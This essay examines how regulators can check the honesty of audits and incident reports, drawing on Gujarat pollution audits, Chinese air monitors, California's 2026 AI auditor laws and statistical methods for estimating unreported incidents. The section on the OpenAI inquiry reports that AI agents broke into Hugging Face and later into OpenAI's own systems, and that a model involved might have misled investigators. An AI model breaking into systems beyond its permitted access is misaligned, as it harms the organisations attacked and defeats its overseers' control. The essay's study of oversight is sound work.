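*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant and analyzing the samples in a laboratory would have cost about 40,000. An auditor could charge that little only by skipping some of the work, which suited a plant that wanted a clean report.

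Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
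- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Repeating one reading in five as a check is a stronger deterrent than it may seem, because if an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be repeated.

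Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen. The table shows the results there for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler.

| Particulate readings under the usual arrangement | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
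| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the usual arrangement, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the difference can't be explained by more honest firms taking the new jobs.

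Pollution also fell at the plants with the new arrangement, and about six months after the last audits it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above it. Those plants had the most to fear, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. More accurate reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

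The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because no plant got only one of them, so a government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on cutting false reports by 80%. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. Central payment wouldn't help much if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee was too low to cover the work. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect, but anything else that changed at those plants at the same time could have caused the increase.

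### Automatic monitors in China

Automated reporting can also prevent false readings. China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and it suspected local officials of tampering with the figures. When it automated the monitors, reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particulates, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, according to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022). Cities switched on different days, and the air is unlikely to have become dirtier in each city on exactly the day it switched, so the jump is a good measure of how much too low the earlier figures were. The estimates cover 123 cities, and reported pollution rose in more than 70% of them, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), so a few dishonest cities can't account for the result.

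Automation didn't end the tampering, because city governments still ran the stations. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and those in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid directly, much as the researchers had done in Gujarat.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found from procurement records that, after a 2016 reform, cities started giving other business to the firms that monitored their air. The chance that a city had given its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. Officials also took less action against polluting businesses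 near the stations. By a rough estimate, collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in these cities.

An AI developer can omit less from an automatic log than from a report written by an employee, but it may still control when the logging runs. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines whether local governments in the United States skip measurements when they expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. A regulator could look for similar gaps in an AI developer's logs by comparing the number of conversations logged with the number billed.

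### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the planned two days.

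OpenAI chose the period the researchers could investigate, June 26 to July 13. That left out earlier incidents during training and a later stage in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The researchers agreed not to examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its repairs.

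The researchers could publish the broad terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information from their report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they wrote that it hadn't. This kind of statement is useful because it can alert readers to a serious omission even if they can't know what was removed.

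METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000.

In July, METR had described the access that a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that access with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What the researchers got |
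|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since training was outside the agreed questions |
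| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The researchers had unusually wide access to transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they raised concerns about gaps, it added nearly 1,200 from a much broader search. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and looked for the transcript that contained each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board messages, but it would have had to remove an agent from both to hide it.

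Wijk and colleagues call the inquiry "an excellent precedent" and describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They have good reason to, because they got far more data than outsiders usually see, and OpenAI extended their visit when it could have limited it to two days.

Critics can object that the excluded questions were the ones most likely to embarrass the company. For example, the inquiry couldn't examine how executives handled the two employees' reported warnings about poor monitoring. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it was one of the models involved in the breach. They write that they can't rule out being misled by it.

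The outside reviewers also disclose that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even a group that takes no fee can depend on a company for access. A regulator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

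### California's new rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about who may check AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law as the first framework of its kind in the country. The state will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk. On July 1, the bill was still about a new standards and safety commission, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria.

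Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The criteria must also consider whether the company controls the verifier. The agency must write procedures for suspending verifiers for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but they might want to, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

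The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The agency must set up a public register by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

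Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterward. The final law also has a broader rule against auditing a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

| | Gujarat's usual arrangement | Gujarat's experiment | California's two laws |
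|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The company may pay, but not according to the result |
| Who accredits auditors | The state regulator | The state regulator | The Government Operations Agency |
| Does anyone routinely repeat the auditor's work? | No | Yes, for 20% of readings | The laws don't require it |
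| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Not under these laws |

California's arrangement is therefore more like the one that failed in Gujarat than the one that worked. The ban on fees that depend on the result would stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year.

The laws may matter more later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum sees them as the first step toward required audits, according to MLex (2026). Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California's November recommendations include compulsory independent testing. If California makes audits compulsory, it could also assign the auditors and pay them from a fund. The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature because AI auditing still lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. A register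 of auditors who each use their own methods could give buyers false confidence, which is a good reason to settle the standards before requiring anyone to pay for an audit.

### Inspecting a random sample of logs

If an auditor reads only the records a company hands over, the audit will have the same selection bias as the company's own reports. Having the auditor draw the records at random removes that bias, as long as the company can't alter the log after learning which records were drawn. The company could file a digital fingerprint of each day's log with the regulator. This short code would no longer match the log if anyone later changed an entry.

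Sampling ordinary conversations works well for finding common problems but poorly for rare ones. If an inspector reads 3,000 random conversations and finds nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous conversations is probably below 1 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in a million, the inspector would have to read 3 million and still find nothing.

An inspector can estimate how many incidents a developer left out by sampling the records where unreported incidents are likely to be. Suppose a developer's security tools raised 2,000 alerts last year, and the developer reported 40 of them to the state as incidents. The inspector draws 200 of the other 1,960 at random and finds 6 that the developer should have reported. That rate of 3% implies about 59 unreported incidents among the 1,960, so the developer reported 40 of about 99 incidents, or 40%. With only 6 cases in the sample, the true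 number of unreported incidents could be anywhere from about 20 to 130, but even at the low end, the developer would have failed to report a third of its incidents.

This can't detect incidents that never caused an alert. To test for those, a regulator could create some events itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor deliberately changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the regulator's staff could use ordinary accounts to send a developer 50 realistic complaints about harmful advice. If 20 of them reached the file from which the developer prepares its reports, the developer's chance of recording such a complaint would be about 40%. The developer mustn't be able to recognize the accounts, or it will handle those complaints more carefully than real ones.

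### Estimating incidents that nobody listed

Regulators can also estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If the outsiders' incidents are typical in this respect, developers reported 40% of all incidents, so the total is

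40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody listed. Because the overlap is small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 75 to 150.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. That is often wrong, because the most conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both. The next table shows an invented year with 200 incidents that would produce almost exactly the same lists.

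| | Incidents that happened | Reported by developers | Found by outsiders | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 60 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Quiet | 140 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, half the true number. Separating the two kinds of incident helps a little. For the conspicuous incidents, 30 × 24 ÷ 12 gives the correct total of 60. The quiet ones have no overlap, so the formula can't give an estimate, but a regulator would at least learn that it knew very little about them.

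Copying between lists causes the same error. If outsiders build their list partly from developers' announcements, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if developers leave out incidents because they have already been in the news. If they left out 6 of the 12 shared incidents for this reason, their list would shrink from 40 to 34, and the estimate would rise to 34 × 30 ÷ 6 = 170, even though the actual number of incidents had not changed.

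Matching the lists can be difficult too. If 3 of the 12 shared incidents are described so differently that nobody recognizes them as the same events, the overlap falls to 9 and the estimate rises to 133. California, New York and Illinois will publish only anonymized information about incidents, so outsiders may be unable to match them, but state officials could because they will have the original reports.

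A third list, such as incidents reported by employees, would let analysts test whether the first two depend on each other. But adding lists cannot reveal harms that have no chance of appearing on any of them. So if the main worry is that all the lists favor conspicuous incidents, it is often safest to treat an estimate from overlapping lists as a minimum.

### Best and worst cases

When a regulator has no good estimate of how much is missing, it can still calculate the best and worst cases, using an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed for incomplete data.

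Suppose a developer registers 1,000 test runs but files results for only 800, and the model behaved dangerously in 40 of those 800. The developer can truthfully report a rate of 5%. If the model behaved safely in all 200 missing runs, the true rate is 4%. If it behaved dangerously in all of them, the rate is 24%. A regulator can calculate this range without assuming anything about the developer's honesty, but it has to know that there were 1,000 runs.

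If the rule allows a rate of up to 12%, the range of 4% to 24% doesn't settle whether the model passes. The regulator then obtains 150 of the missing results and finds dangerous behavior in 20. The range narrows to between 6% and 11%, so the model passes even if all 50 remaining runs were dangerous, and the regulator doesn't need to obtain those results.

Incidents are harder to check because nobody has a list of the unreported ones. Forty reports could come from 40 incidents or 40,000. To calculate a worst case, the regulator needs to know the minimum share of incidents that get reported. If staged complaints and log inspections show that this share is at least 25%, the 40 reports came from at most 160 incidents.

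The same calculation works for comparing benefits with harms. Suppose a record lists 80 benefits and 10 harms of similar size, and the regulator knows only that between 50% and 100% of benefits and between 5% and 50% of harms get reported. The true totals are then 80 to 160 benefits and 20 to 200 harms, so the system may do anywhere from 0.4 to 8 times as much good as harm. If better evidence raised the minimum reporting rate for harms from 5% to 20%, there would be at most 50 harms, and the lowest possible ratio would be 1.6. The regulator would then know that the system does more good than harm, but not exactly how much more.

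Such a range depends entirely on its minimum, so a regulator that picks 20% because it sounds cautious, without measuring anything, hasn't found the worst case.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers' logs can contain legitimate secrets, such as unpatched security flaws, methods that competitors would like to copy, and instructions that would help an attacker. Inspectors can protect these by working at the developer's offices, as METR's staff did, and by publishing conclusions instead of raw records. They also need a rule about what the company may remove. SB 813's rule for the yearly reports that verifiers send to the state is a good model. A verifier can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for audit reports would let officials check later whether a company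 had cited security to hide a bad result.

Privacy is a stronger objection to inspecting customers' conversations. Someone who asked a chatbot about an abortion or a debt didn't agree to let a state inspector read the conversation, and removing names may not be enough, since people often describe themselves in detail. Inspectors could begin with logs of internal tests, which contain few customers' conversations. For customers' logs, the regulator could ask the developer to run a search on its own computers and send back only counts, as the FDA does with health records in its Sentinel system. Inspectors could then read a small random sample to check the search, with legal penalties for leaks.

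In Gujarat, a reliable audit cost about $900 instead of $480, plus the cost of the repeat readings. Checking AI developers is far more expensive. The computing alone for METR's six-day inquiry was worth about $400,000. But the state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise at least $500,000 a year from each. Paying auditors from the levy would also stop developers from choosing them by price.

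### Too few auditors, and too close to the companies

Funding can't quickly increase the number of people who understand these systems. If only three organizations can audit a frontier developer, choosing among them at random does little to keep them independent of the developer, because each will soon audit it again. Their staff are also the people developers most want to hire. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now, and AB 1405 bans job talks only during the audit.

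Checking whether a developer filed every registered test takes far less expertise than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Regulators could give routine checks to ordinary auditors and save the specialists for hard questions. They could also have a university team repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Repeating an audit would be harder with an AI model than with a factory chimney, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then, so developers would have to keep a working copy of every audited version.

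China's experience suggests that choosing and paying the auditor centrally isn't enough if the company can reward the auditor in some other way. An AI developer could offer research grants, consulting work, free computing or early access to models. A regulator could ban auditors from taking any of these from a company they audit, but a ban might drive some auditors away. Fisman and colleagues speculate that China didn't ban side contracts because the monitoring firms might then not have bid for the work. With so few qualified AI auditors, a strict ban could leave some developers without one. Requiring auditors to disclose every benefit they receive would drive fewer of them away, but it would also prevent fewer of these rewards.

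Fisman and colleagues could detect the collusion because satellites measured the same air, and neither the cities nor the monitoring firms controlled the satellites. AI has no single equivalent to the satellite data, but insurance claims, reports from victims and tests by independent researchers could serve the same purpose for some harms. If a developer gives its auditor other business and the auditor's findings soon become more favorable, but victims' reports don't fall, the regulator should have a different auditor repeat the audit.
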